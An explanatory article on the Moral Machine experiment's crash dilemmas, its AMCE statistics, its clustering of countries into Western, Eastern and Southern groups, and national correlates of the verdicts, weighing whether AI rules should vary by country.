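# Differences between countries in Moral Machine verdicts, and whether AI rules should vary by country

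## What did the Moral Machine ask, and what do its numbers mean?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016. By December 2017, visitors had made 39.6 million decisions, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed by country in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors from most countries had the same preferences on most choices, but those preferences were much stronger in some countries than in others, and the differences seemed to follow cultural lines. This finding has contributed to a debate about whether rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should vary by country.

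### The dilemma

The Moral Machine is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers used such cases to test moral principles against intuitions, and psychologists later used them to study how people make moral judgments.

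In the version for self-driving cars, software replaces the bystander. A car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians on a crossing, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a barrier, which will kill the passenger. A human driver would react on impulse, but a manufacturer or regulator can decide calmly, years in advance, what the car will do.

Crashes like those in the Moral Machine hardly ever happen. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) concede that the scenario requires an unsafe speed near a crossing, failed brakes, no other way to stop, and pedestrians who stand frozen in the road. They still defend it, partly because a single such crash could badly damage public trust, and partly because ordinary driving involves a less extreme form of the same trade-off. For example, a car in a middle lane between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk between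 them whenever it gives one more room. Suppose two programs each cut deaths from 100 to 20, but 15 passengers and five cyclists die under the first, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under the second. Someone has to choose between the programs, and the researchers admit that answers to the all-or-nothing dilemma do not settle that choice. They offer those answers as a starting point for studying it.

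### A session on the site

Each dilemma consisted of two pictures and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one picture the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed the other group. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The deaths and the identities of everyone involved were certain. A button opened a written description for anyone who could not make out the figures.

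Each click records one respondent's forced choice between two answers to one dilemma. Respondents could not answer "treat them equally" or tell the car to slow down and stop. The researchers deliberately left out the option to stop so that nobody could avoid the hard choice.

In the example that Awad and colleagues illustrate, a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

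Software assembled each group of one to five characters from a cast of 20: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female versions of an executive, a doctor and an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was fully random, and the other twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of lives, age, social status, fitness and gender. For age, the software selected up to five pairs, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex, and put the younger characters on one side and the older ones on the other. The elderly trio and the family-like trio in the car match this pattern exactly.

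The software then randomly varied three more attributes in each line-up: whether sparing a given group meant swerving or carrying on, whether one group was in the car or both were on foot, and whether the pedestrians had a green light, a red light or no light. That makes nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas, more than four-fifths of which are variations on the number of lives. Because the software combined features at random, a tendency to spare children cannot be a by-product of children happening to cross on green more often.

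### Who answered

The researchers did not recruit participants. The site began as a companion survey to an earlier paper on self-driving cars, and Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that it crashed half an hour after launch. The researchers modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to be shared, ending each session with a summary that compared the visitor's choices with everybody else's. It reached the front page of Reddit twice, YouTubers played through it on camera, and it spread widely on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK.

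Between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part. By the end, the site was available in ten languages. It identified each visitor's country from their IP address, so "Japan" in the results means people who were online in Japan, whatever their nationality. The largest national group had 448,125 people, while 103 countries and territories had fewer than 100 each. Worldwide totals are therefore weighted towards the places with the most traffic, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France.

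The sample also leans towards young men. Among respondents to an optional demographic survey, 27% were women, and most had gone through college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers to match census figures on age, sex, income and education, and the preferences kept their direction and order except for the weak one between pedestrians and passengers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team ran the check only for the United States. Reweighting also assumes, for example, that 60-year-old women who played the game have the same preferences as those who didn't.

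### What an AMCE is

The headline figures are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. They come from conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of a package counts when people choose between whole packages, such as candidates in an election. For age, the calculation is

AMCE = (share of cases in which respondents spare the young) − (share in which they spare the old),

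averaged over everything else in the scenario: who was in the car, who had the green light, who would die if the car did nothing.

Worldwide, the AMCE for age was 0.49, which is the share of cases in which respondents spared the young minus the share in which they spared the old. Each of these dilemmas set a younger group against an older one, and respondents had to spare one of them, so the two shares add up to 1. Respondents therefore spared the young in about 74.5% of cases, since (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745, and the old in about 25.5%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that respondents always spared the young.

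The arithmetic works only because young groups always faced old ones. If each group had faced a group of its own age in half of its appearances, young groups would have survived 74.5% of the time against the old and 50% against the young, or 62.25% on average. Old groups would have survived 37.75% of the time. The AMCE would have halved to 0.245, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. The researchers added some like-against-like dilemmas late in the project but kept them out of the main results for this reason.

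What the number measures is how often people choose something. Three quite different populations would all produce 0.49:

- Everyone spares the young about three times in four and lets other things, such as a red light, decide the rest.
- 49% of people always spare the young, and the other 51% toss a coin.
- 74.5% of people always spare the young, and 25.5% always spare the old.

Each click counts the same whether the respondent agonised over it or hardly cared. An AMCE does reflect an attribute's weight relative to the others in the game, so an attribute that people allow to override the traffic lights will score higher than one they use to break ties. But a high AMCE can come from a weak preference that people follow consistently.

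Verdicts are also a poor guide to what laws people want. Someone who wants the law to forbid cars from treating people differently by age must still choose one of the two pictures. If she chooses the one in which the child lives, the Moral Machine records her choice as a preference for the young.

The project's public results map uses a different scale. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the map rescales each preference across 117 countries so that the weakest national figure becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. On the preference for sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries, though its respondents could still have spared the larger group most of the time.

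### The worldwide order

The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest, with the contrast behind each.

| | Respondents favoured | over | The contrast on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | humans | pets | people against an equal number of dogs and cats |
| 2 | more lives | fewer lives | a group against the same group plus one to four others |
| 3 | the young | the old | younger against older, same number and sex |
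| 4 | lawful pedestrians | unlawful pedestrians | crossing on green against crossing on red |
| 5 | higher status | lower status | executives against homeless people |
| 6 | the fit | the less fit | athletes, average adults and large people, in pairs |
| 7 | females | males | each female character against her male counterpart |
| 8 | pedestrians | passengers | people on foot against people in the car, no traffic lights |
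| 9 | staying on course | swerving | present in every dilemma |

The first three preferences were clearly stronger than the rest. The weakest was for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, a split of 53 to 47. Dividing the respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion changed the size of these preferences but never reversed one. For example, men and women both favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

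The AMCE for species, in the first row of the table, averages over all 18 human characters, so it doesn't show differences between them. The researchers also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters with an ordinary adult standing alone. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman did best. The cat did worst, then the criminal, then the dog, so respondents were more willing to spare a dog than a criminal.

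Researchers still use the nine numbers to evaluate machines. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each language model by the distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones.

### What the data were for

Programming real cars to match the averages would go beyond what the researchers said they wanted. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer, and wrote that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They argued that the preferences were still worth collecting because people will not buy a car, or tolerate it on the road, if they find its rules repugnant. In a footnote, they said they do not endorse valuing some human beings above others.

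Awad and colleagues argued in 2020 that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle the trade-offs. In their view, experts who cannot agree may use public opinion to break the tie, and experts who overrule public opinion should know what it is so that they can explain their decision. A German commission overruled it when it rejected distinctions by age. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team also reject turning the verdicts directly into policy or a car's code.

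Some of what the team wrote and built goes beyond this modest account. The team ends the 2018 paper by looking forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", once a community has decided what it believes to be right. Iyad Rahwan, one of the site's creators, also worked with the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University and others on a project that turned the votes into a decision procedure. The Outline reported that the site had collected some 18 million votes by then, and that the system chooses the same victim as the average Moral Machine voter would. According to Big Think, Procaccia called the system a proof of concept and said it was not ready for deployment.

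LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that such uses substitute survey data for moral facts. A program that scores well has matched average opinion, which may or may not be right. The objection is sound against the voting system and against any benchmark that treats closeness to the average as a sign of ethical quality. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that regulators do better when they know what the public thinks.

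Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters with different sets of preferences, and wrote that a universal machine ethics would require preferences shared by all people in all countries. Such agreement is different from universalism, the view that the same moral truths hold for everyone, whatever their society believes. Relativism is the view that what is right depends on the moral beliefs of a society or culture. A universalist can conclude from the differences between countries that some countries are mistaken, or that people with the same values live under different conditions. A relativist may take the same differences as a record of what is right in each place, provided that the verdicts express what people there really believe.

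The differences between countries raise the questions of what they show about the people who answered, and whether they should affect the rules for AI, and how. Answering the first question would not settle the second, since a moral universalist can accept local traffic rules, and a moral relativist may still want a single rule for a car that crosses borders.

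## How were the three clusters found, and how do they differ?

Awad and colleagues found the three clusters with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until only one is left. The calculation used only each country's nine AMCEs, with no data on geography, language or religion. Some familiar groupings still appeared, such as the Scandinavian countries and most of Latin America. It is harder to explain why Japan and Pakistan are in the same cluster and why France and Germany are in different ones.

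### From AMCEs to distances

The team kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. Each counts equally in the clustering, though the smallest sample had only 101 people.

For every country, the team converted the nine AMCEs into z-scores, which show how far the country lies from the average country:

z = (country's AMCE − mean AMCE of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

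A country with a z-score of 0 for sparing the young has an average preference for the young. A country with a z-score of −1 has a preference one standard deviation weaker than average, though its respondents may still spare the young most of the time.

The distance between two countries is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance in nine dimensions, one for each preference. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two countries' z-scores.

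The conversion to z-scores gives a weak preference the same weight as a strong one. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues plot the AMCEs of all 130 countries. For sparing humans over pets, they range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so respondents spared the humans in 65% of cases in some countries and 85% in others. For staying on course, they range only from about 0 to 0.1, or from 50% to 55% of cases. After the conversion, both preferences vary equally between countries, and each accounts for exactly one-ninth of the total variation.

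Without z-scores, the preferences that vary most in absolute terms would have dominated the result. But z-scores also give weak preferences as much weight as strong ones. In their manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course seem too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates, yet those two preferences supply two-ninths of the variation behind the clusters.

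Countries that strongly favour sparing the larger group also tend to strongly favour sparing the young (the correlation is 0.65), so whatever underlies both preferences counts almost twice in the clustering.

Small samples add noise. Visitors made about 17 decisions each on average, of which two or three were about age, so a country with 101 respondents has fewer than 300 age dilemmas. With so few, chance alone will typically move the country's AMCE for age by about 0.05 in either direction, which is a lot when the national figures differ by about 0.3 from lowest to highest. Guernsey, an island of some 60,000 people, has the strongest preference for the young in the data set, and chance may be part of the reason.

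### Ward's method, with four invented countries

Once the distances are known, the method needs a rule for choosing which groups to join. The team used Ward's method, which tries to keep each group compact. It measures the spread of a group by adding up the squared distances from its members to its centre, which is their average position. Joining two groups usually increases the total spread, and Ward's method joins the pair for which the increase is smallest. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the increase is

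cost = (n₁ × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂) × (distance between the two centres)²

Suppose that four invented countries have AMCEs for only two attributes, age and staying on course.

| | AMCE, young | AMCE, staying on course | z, young | z, staying on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | 0.43 | 0.058 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Borland | 0.49 | 0.046 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Cordia | 0.51 | 0.074 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Delmark | 0.57 | 0.062 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

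The merging then goes as follows:

1. Avaria and Borland differ by 1.2 on both z-scores, so the squared distance between them is 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88. Each group has one member, so joining them costs (1 × 1) / (1 + 1) × 2.88 = 1.44. No other pair is cheaper.
2. Cordia and Delmark are exactly as close to each other, so they join next, also at a cost of 1.44. Adding Cordia to the first pair would have cost 3.89.
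3. The two pairs have their centres at (−0.8, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.8), and the squared distance between these is 5.12. Joining them costs (2 × 2) / (2 + 2) × 5.12 = 5.12.

Converting the AMCEs to z-scores changes which two countries join first. On the raw AMCEs, Borland and Cordia are the most alike of any pair, with gaps of 0.02 on sparing the young and 0.028 on staying on course, so they would have joined first. After the conversion they are as far apart as any two countries in the example, because countries hardly differ on staying on course and a gap of 0.028 is large for that attribute.

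### Where to cut the tree

The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, with single countries as its leaves and the final group as its root. Researchers get clusters by choosing a height at which to cut the tree. In the toy example, the merge criterion jumps from 1.44 to 5.12 at the last step, which is a fair reason to stop before it and report two groups. Stopping one step earlier would give three groups.

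The method can find groups that aren't there. Given 130 rows of random numbers, it would still produce a tree that could be cut into three clusters. Ward's method also tends to produce clusters of comparable size, even when countries differ only gradually, because it penalizes joining two large groups.

Awad and colleagues chose three clusters because the tree has three large branches near its root, and because those branches fit existing views about cultural and geographical groups. With one merge more or fewer, there would have been two or four clusters. The team also cut the tree into nine clusters to compare the result with an established map of cultures.

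The data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different cut. But published reanalyses that do this are hard to find, and other researchers have largely taken the three clusters as given. For example, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* compares Eastern, Southern and Western countries.

### Which countries fall where

The table lists each cluster's main members and distinctive preferences, according to Awad and colleagues. "Stronger" and "weaker" are relative to the other clusters.

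| Cluster | Main members | Preferences that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe, Australia and New Zealand | stronger for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, China, Taiwan and South Korea; Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | weaker for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | most of Latin America; France and some places with French influence | stronger for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

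The team named the clusters after the overall pattern of their members, and many countries don't match the names. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* pointed out that the Western cluster includes Kenya and South Africa. The cluster also includes Spain, which is next to Portugal in the tree and apart from the Spanish-speaking Latin American countries.

France, the best-known oddity, belongs to the Southern cluster, along with French overseas territories and some former colonies. In the finer split into nine groups, Awad and colleagues put France with Réunion, New Caledonia, Morocco and Algeria, but also with Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia. French influence might explain the first four, but it doesn't explain the last four.

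In the Eastern cluster, countries with a Confucian tradition share a branch with Islamic ones. In the nine-way split, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Indonesia and Malaysia stay with Japan and China, while Pakistan, Iran and Egypt form another group with India, Nepal and Armenia, so this split doesn't follow religious lines either.

Other groupings at this level are also surprising. Brazil is grouped with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, while Turkey and the Philippines are grouped with Mexico and Argentina. The group that contains the United States and Britain also includes Vietnam, Tunisia, Iraq and Bangladesh. Some of these pairings may reflect real similarities between the countries, and others may come from small or unusual samples, but we can't tell which from the tree alone.

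### Differences of strength

Respondents in the three clusters usually favour sparing the same groups, and differ mainly in how often they do so. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* checked three of the nine preferences in all 130 countries and found that respondents in every country, on balance, spared the larger group, the young and people of higher status. Awad and colleagues report that respondents in nearly all countries also favoured women over men.

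For age, the figures in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* imply that the weakest national AMCE was about 0.32 and the strongest, Guernsey's, was 0.64. Respondents therefore spared the young in about 66% of cases in the country with the weakest preference and 82% in Guernsey. A car that followed the majority in each country would spare the younger group everywhere if the two groups differed only in age.

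The strength of a preference starts to matter when it conflicts with another. Suppose a car must hit either a child who is crossing on red or an adult who is crossing on green. Two countries that favour both the young and the lawful could still give different verdicts if they weigh those preferences differently. The Eastern cluster has a weaker preference for the young than the Southern one but about the same preference for the lawful, so Eastern countries should be more likely than Southern ones to spare the adult. This is only an inference from averages, since an AMCE doesn't show how people decide a particular conflict.

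Awad and colleagues describe only the preferences for lawful pedestrians and for pedestrians over passengers as equally strong in all three clusters. That is true of the cluster averages, but individual countries differ a great deal. In the rankings Quartz reported from the public results map, which covers 117 countries, Japan came first for sparing pedestrians over passengers and China came 116th, although both are in the Eastern cluster. China was ninth for sparing the lawful, while India was 97th. A policymaker would learn little about either preference in China from the Eastern average.

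Countries in the Western cluster stand out for a stronger preference for staying on course, but this difference is also smaller than it looks on the team's charts. The preference is the weakest of the nine worldwide, and a large gap in z-scores on it amounts to a few percentage points in how often people let the car go straight on.

### What the checks can show

Awad and colleagues tested the clustering in several ways, and each test answers a different question.

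Two of the tests measure how compact and well separated the groups are. The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the spread between groups by the spread within them, and adjusts for the number of groups. In the toy example, it is 3.6 for two groups and 2.3 for three, which favours two. The silhouette index compares each country's distance from the members of its own group with its distance from the nearest other group.

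To choose a merging rule, the team used these indices to compare Ward's method with two other tree-building rules and with k-means, which sorts countries into a fixed number of groups without building a tree. On the Calinski–Harabasz index, Ward's method scored higher than the other two tree-building rules with fewer than 20 groups, but k-means scored higher still. On the silhouette index, a rule based on the average distance between members scored highest with fewer than ten groups, and Ward's method scored highest only with more groups.

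This makes Ward's method a reasonable choice overall, but neither index ranks it first at three groups, the number in the paper's main result. The indices also can't show whether the countries form real groups. Both require at least two groups, so neither can score the possibility that countries are spread out evenly with no natural divisions.

Another test compared the clusters with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries in groups such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Confucian countries, largely on the basis of their answers to the World Values Survey. The map has nine groups, so the team cut its own tree into nine. It then scored the match in two ways:

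- *Purity* labels each cluster with its most common cultural group and counts the countries that fit the label. The result was 59%.
- *Maximum matching* does the same but allows each cultural group to serve as the label for only one cluster. The result was 54%.

The team also assigned countries to nine groups at random 1,000 times, and these random groupings scored far lower. This is good evidence that the verdicts contain some cultural signal, since random clicking would be unlikely to reproduce even part of a map drawn from a different survey. But the test is easy to pass, because any grouping that loosely followed geography would also beat random assignment, and about four countries in ten still don't fit their cluster's label. Because the test used nine groups, it also provides little evidence about whether three is the right number.

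The team also tested whether language could have produced the clusters, since a translation of the written descriptions might have swayed all its readers the same way. When the team excluded every response for which the visitor had opened the description, the three clusters changed only slightly. Spain's distance from Latin America in the clustering also suggests that language was not the cause, since respondents in both places could use the same Spanish version of the site.

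This largely rules out the wording of the descriptions as the cause, but language could still have affected the results in other ways. Visitors who relied on the pictures had still read the site's instructions, and many had arrived through social networks in their own language, which could have brought in different kinds of people. The changes that did occur were mostly among the countries with French connections, where the team had suspected an effect of language, so the French part of the Southern cluster deserves more caution than the rest.

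The team also showed that countries in the same cluster have more strongly correlated z-scores, and that the clusters occupy different regions of a chart that compresses the nine AMCEs into two dimensions. Both results make the pattern easier to see, but they aren't independent evidence for it because they come from the same nine numbers as the tree.

### Why a score of zero does not mean indifference

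The public results map scores countries from 0 to 1, and these scores have often been mistaken for measures of what people want. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* traced Japan's 0.00 for sparing more lives to an AMCE of 0.374, which means that respondents in Japan spared the larger group in about 69% of cases. The 0.00 does not mean, as a reader might assume, that people in Japan don't care how many die.

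Neither the bottom nor the middle of the scale is a natural reference point. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* describes 0.50 as the median country's score, but 0.50 is halfway between the weakest preference and the strongest. If most countries score near one end, the median can be far from 0.50.

A country's score also depends on which other countries are on the map. The map seems to leave out Guernsey and Réunion, which have the two strongest preferences for the young in the full data set. Mexico scores 0.68 for sparing the young, but the same answers would give it a score of about 0.56 if all 130 countries were included.

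Readers can make a similar mistake with charts of z-scores and with the Moral Machine results tool, which draws each country against a grey area for the world average. A country that falls inside the grey area for the young still favours them, but less than average, so it can look as if it disfavours them.

Quartz made this mistake when it wrote that people in the Eastern cluster were "more likely to prefer saving older people over saving the young", and gave China's rank of 115th out of 117 as an example. But China's score on the map is 0.10, which converts to an AMCE of about 0.35, so respondents in China spared the young about twice as often as the old.

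High ranks can mislead as well. France ranked fourth for saving the most lives, which a writer in Prospect, a British magazine, took as a sign of its commitment to *égalité*. But a rank doesn't show how far France is ahead of the countries below it, and a preference for saving more people is not the same as a belief in equality. By Quartz's account, France also ranked second for sparing women over men.

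## Why do verdicts track institutions, individualism and inequality?

The strength of a country's preferences correlates with other facts about the country, such as how rich or unequal it is. Awad and colleagues compared the national verdicts with six published measures and reported seven correlations. They suggested explanations but said they were not trying to establish the causes.

| Countries that score higher on | have | Rank correlation | Countries |
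|---|---|---|---|
| individualism | a stronger preference for more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| individualism | a stronger preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| rule of law | a stronger preference for lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | a stronger preference for lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| income inequality (Gini coefficient) | a stronger preference for higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
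| women's health and survival | a stronger preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
| cultural distance from the United States | verdicts further from American ones | 0.49 | 72 |

The team also takes these links as a sign that the data are reliable. Like the partial match with the cultural map, the links show that the verdicts are not just noise. They are weaker evidence that respondents were typical of their countries, because how much respondents differ from their compatriots can depend on national wealth. Fewer people were online in poor countries in 2016 and 2017, so respondents there were probably a more select group.

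### What a correlation of 0.41 means

All seven figures are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the countries on two measures. If no countries are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. A result of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 means that they have no overall tendency to agree, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Here are eight invented countries:

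| | Gini | Rank | AMCE, higher status | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 29 | 2 | 0.34 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 31 | 3 | 0.28 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 33 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 45 | 5 | 0.38 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 47 | 6 | 0.42 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 50 | 7 | 0.36 | 5 | 4 |
| H | 53 | 8 | 0.40 | 7 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (8 × 63) = 0.76.

Because the method uses ranks, one extreme country can't dominate the result. But a rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences are, so a tiny gap between two countries counts as much as a wide one.

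The rank correlation between inequality and the preference for sparing people of higher status is 0.41. Squaring it gives 0.17, so countries' ranks on one measure account for about 17% of the variation in their ranks on the other. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more unequal of two randomly chosen countries will have the stronger preference for higher status about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. The strongest correlation in the first table, 0.50, accounts for 25% of the variation in ranks, and the weakest, 0.29, for about 8%.

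### Individualism, numbers and age

The individualism scores come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. He based them largely on the answers to about 30 questions from IBM employees around the world, originally surveyed around 1970. The correlations therefore compare two unusual groups, the staff of a computer company and the mostly young and male visitors to a website almost half a century later, so it is somewhat impressive that the results agree at all.

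Awad and colleagues explain the link between individualism and sparing more lives by saying that individualistic cultures emphasize the distinctive value of each person. Each additional person on the crossing is then another reason to spare the group. They report in the supplement that individualism also goes with a stronger preference for humans over pets (0.47), which they explain in a similar way.

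This explanation is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. People who see each individual as distinctive might refuse to add up lives, and a culture that puts the group first might choose to save the larger group. Individualism also correlates with other national traits, such as wealth and relational mobility (how easily people can leave old relationships and form new ones), and any of these could explain the link.

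The team suggests that respect for elders explains the differences over age. In its account, collectivist societies are often hierarchical and expect people to obey older relatives, so their members are less willing to sacrifice an old person for a young one. The Eastern cluster fits this explanation well. China, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan all have low individualism scores on Hofstede's scale, and the cluster has the weakest preference for sparing the young.

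Respect for elders doesn't explain the Latin American results well. Guatemala, Ecuador, Venezuela and Colombia have some of the lowest individualism scores in the world on Hofstede's scale, yet most of Latin America belongs to the Southern cluster, which has the strongest preference for sparing the young. If collectivism by itself weakened that preference, these countries should resemble Indonesia. Individualism and the preference for the young still have a correlation of 0.43 across all 87 countries, so the pattern must be fairly strong elsewhere. But respect for elders can't be the whole explanation unless it is a much smaller part of collectivism in Latin America than in East Asia.

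The preferences for more lives and for the young tend to go together, so the two individualism results also overlap, and one underlying difference between countries could produce both. Awad and colleagues warned that the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics, because it affects the two preferences that arguably matter most to policymakers. Since countries differ in how strongly they hold these preferences, the obstacle arises mainly when the preferences conflict with others.

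### Jaywalking and the rule of law

The World Bank's rule of law index measures perceptions of how far people trust and obey the rules of their society. It covers contract enforcement, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. Respondents in countries with low scores were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed on red. Awad and colleagues suggest that these respondents see people break rules more often and get punished less often, so they give less weight to a red light.

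The team bases this idea on an experiment about lying. In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die in private, and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should report each number about equally often. Students were more honest in countries that scored lower on an index of rule violations such as corruption, tax evasion and political fraud.

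The causation could also run the other way, with dishonest people producing corrupt institutions. To reduce this problem, Gächter and Schulz used index values from 2003, when the students were too young to have influenced them. The students' parents could still have shaped both the institutions and the students' honesty, and the researchers describe their results as consistent with theories in which institutions and values develop together. Schulz also co-wrote the Moral Machine paper, whose supplement allows for both directions: people who grow up with reliable institutions learn to follow rules, and weak institutions may reflect a population that was less inclined to follow rules in the first place.

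The experiment makes the proposed mechanism more credible, but it gave students a chance to break a rule for their own gain, whereas Moral Machine respondents decided whether someone else who had broken a rule should get less protection. A person who would never cheat might still think that jaywalkers don't deserve to die.

People may also judge jaywalkers differently because their streets are different. Where crossings are rare, signals are broken or drivers ignore them, a pedestrian who crosses on red may have had no better option. Respondents there could value obedience to the law as much as people elsewhere and still blame the pedestrian less. The rule of law index can't separate this explanation from a difference in values because it doesn't measure traffic behaviour. A better test would compare the verdicts with national rates of jaywalking, or with how often the police fine people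 for it.

GDP per person predicts the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians about as well as the rule of law does. Rich countries tend to have strong institutions and more working traffic signals, so the influence of income is hard to separate from that of institutions. The gap between the two correlations, 0.34 and 0.30, means little, especially as they cover different sets of countries.

The effect is also small. Awad and colleagues estimate that a country one standard deviation higher on the index prefers to spare the lawful by 3.4 percentage points more. If this refers to the AMCE, as the wording suggests, respondents there spare the lawful in only 1.7 more cases in 100. There are also clear exceptions. China, for example, ranks near the top for sparing the lawful, but the World Bank has never placed it among the countries with the strongest rule of law.

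The rule of law also correlates with preferences unrelated to traffic lights. In countries with higher scores, respondents more strongly favoured humans over pets (0.32) and larger groups over smaller ones (0.23), and favoured high-status characters less (−0.30). The team relates these results to ideals of human rights and equality before the law. The index may also partly reflect a broader difference between countries, since tolerance of rule-breaking wouldn't explain why people choose a person over a dog.

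### Inequality and status

Respondents in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues offer two explanations in the main paper and another in the supplement.

- *Living with inequality shapes judgment.* People who see the rich treated better every day may come to find it normal, and carry this over into their verdicts.
- *Egalitarian norms shape both.* A society that believes in equality may tolerate less inequality in its economy and also treat executives and homeless people more alike in the game.
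- *The respondents were better off.* People of higher status may be overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries, and may favour characters like themselves.

If living with inequality shapes judgment, narrowing the income gap should weaken the preference for sparing executives, perhaps over a generation. If egalitarian norms shape both the income gap and the verdicts, narrowing the gap would not change the verdicts unless the norms changed too. The published correlation can't distinguish between the first two explanations, because it compares countries over a single period. Repeated surveys in countries where inequality has risen or fallen would help, as would separate measures of how strongly people in each country believe in equality.

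The sampling explanation is easier to check, and the team's results count somewhat against it. Among the 492,921 respondents who gave usable answers to the optional survey, income had no sizable effect on any of the nine preferences once the team took age, sex, education, politics and religion into account. If richer and poorer respondents give similar verdicts, having too many rich ones won't change a country's average much. This evidence isn't decisive, because income is only one part of status and the people who filled in the survey may differ from those who skipped it.

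Awad and colleagues also see a practical danger if the preference comes from well-off respondents, who are likely to be among the first to own driverless cars. Cars that followed the verdicts in an unequal country could protect their wealthy owners at everyone else's expense. Whether the link with inequality discredits the preference itself is a separate question.

### Women's survival and the preference for women

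The World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index includes a measure of women's health and survival. It combines the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which falls where parents abort female foetuses or kill baby girls, with the difference in life expectancy between women and men. Respondents favoured female characters more strongly in countries that scored higher on this measure. Awad and colleagues conclude that men seem more expendable where society devalues women's lives less.

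This is the weakest of the seven correlations. The index also varies little, with most countries between about 0.92 and 0.98, so a rank correlation can turn small differences in survival into large differences in rank. Latin American countries tend to score near the top, and most of them belong to the Southern cluster, where the preference for women is unusually strong. The correlation may therefore depend heavily on one region, where the preference for women could have another cause.

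### Distance from the United States

Awad and colleagues also asked whether countries that are culturally close to the United States give similar verdicts. They measured cultural distance using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. They measured distance in verdicts using the differences between each country's nine AMCEs and the American ones. The two distances had a correlation of 0.49, which suggests that the verdicts reflect culture more broadly and not just opinions about cars. We can't tell from this correlation whether two other countries resemble each other, since both may be equally far from the United States but in different directions.

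The team found an even higher rank correlation, 0.58, with genetic distance from the United States. This measure uses genes that have no effect on behaviour to indicate how long ago two populations separated. Populations that separated recently have had less time to develop different customs and may adopt new ones from each other more readily.

To check that neither result just reflected geography, the team ran regressions that controlled for each country's physical distance from the United States. Both links remained, but the model using cultural distance explained only 18% of the variation in verdict distance (65 countries), and the model using genetic distance explained only 6% (96 countries). The 6% is surprisingly low given a rank correlation of 0.58, which suggests that the relationship is far from linear or depends heavily on which countries the analysis includes.

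### Related countries are not separate evidence

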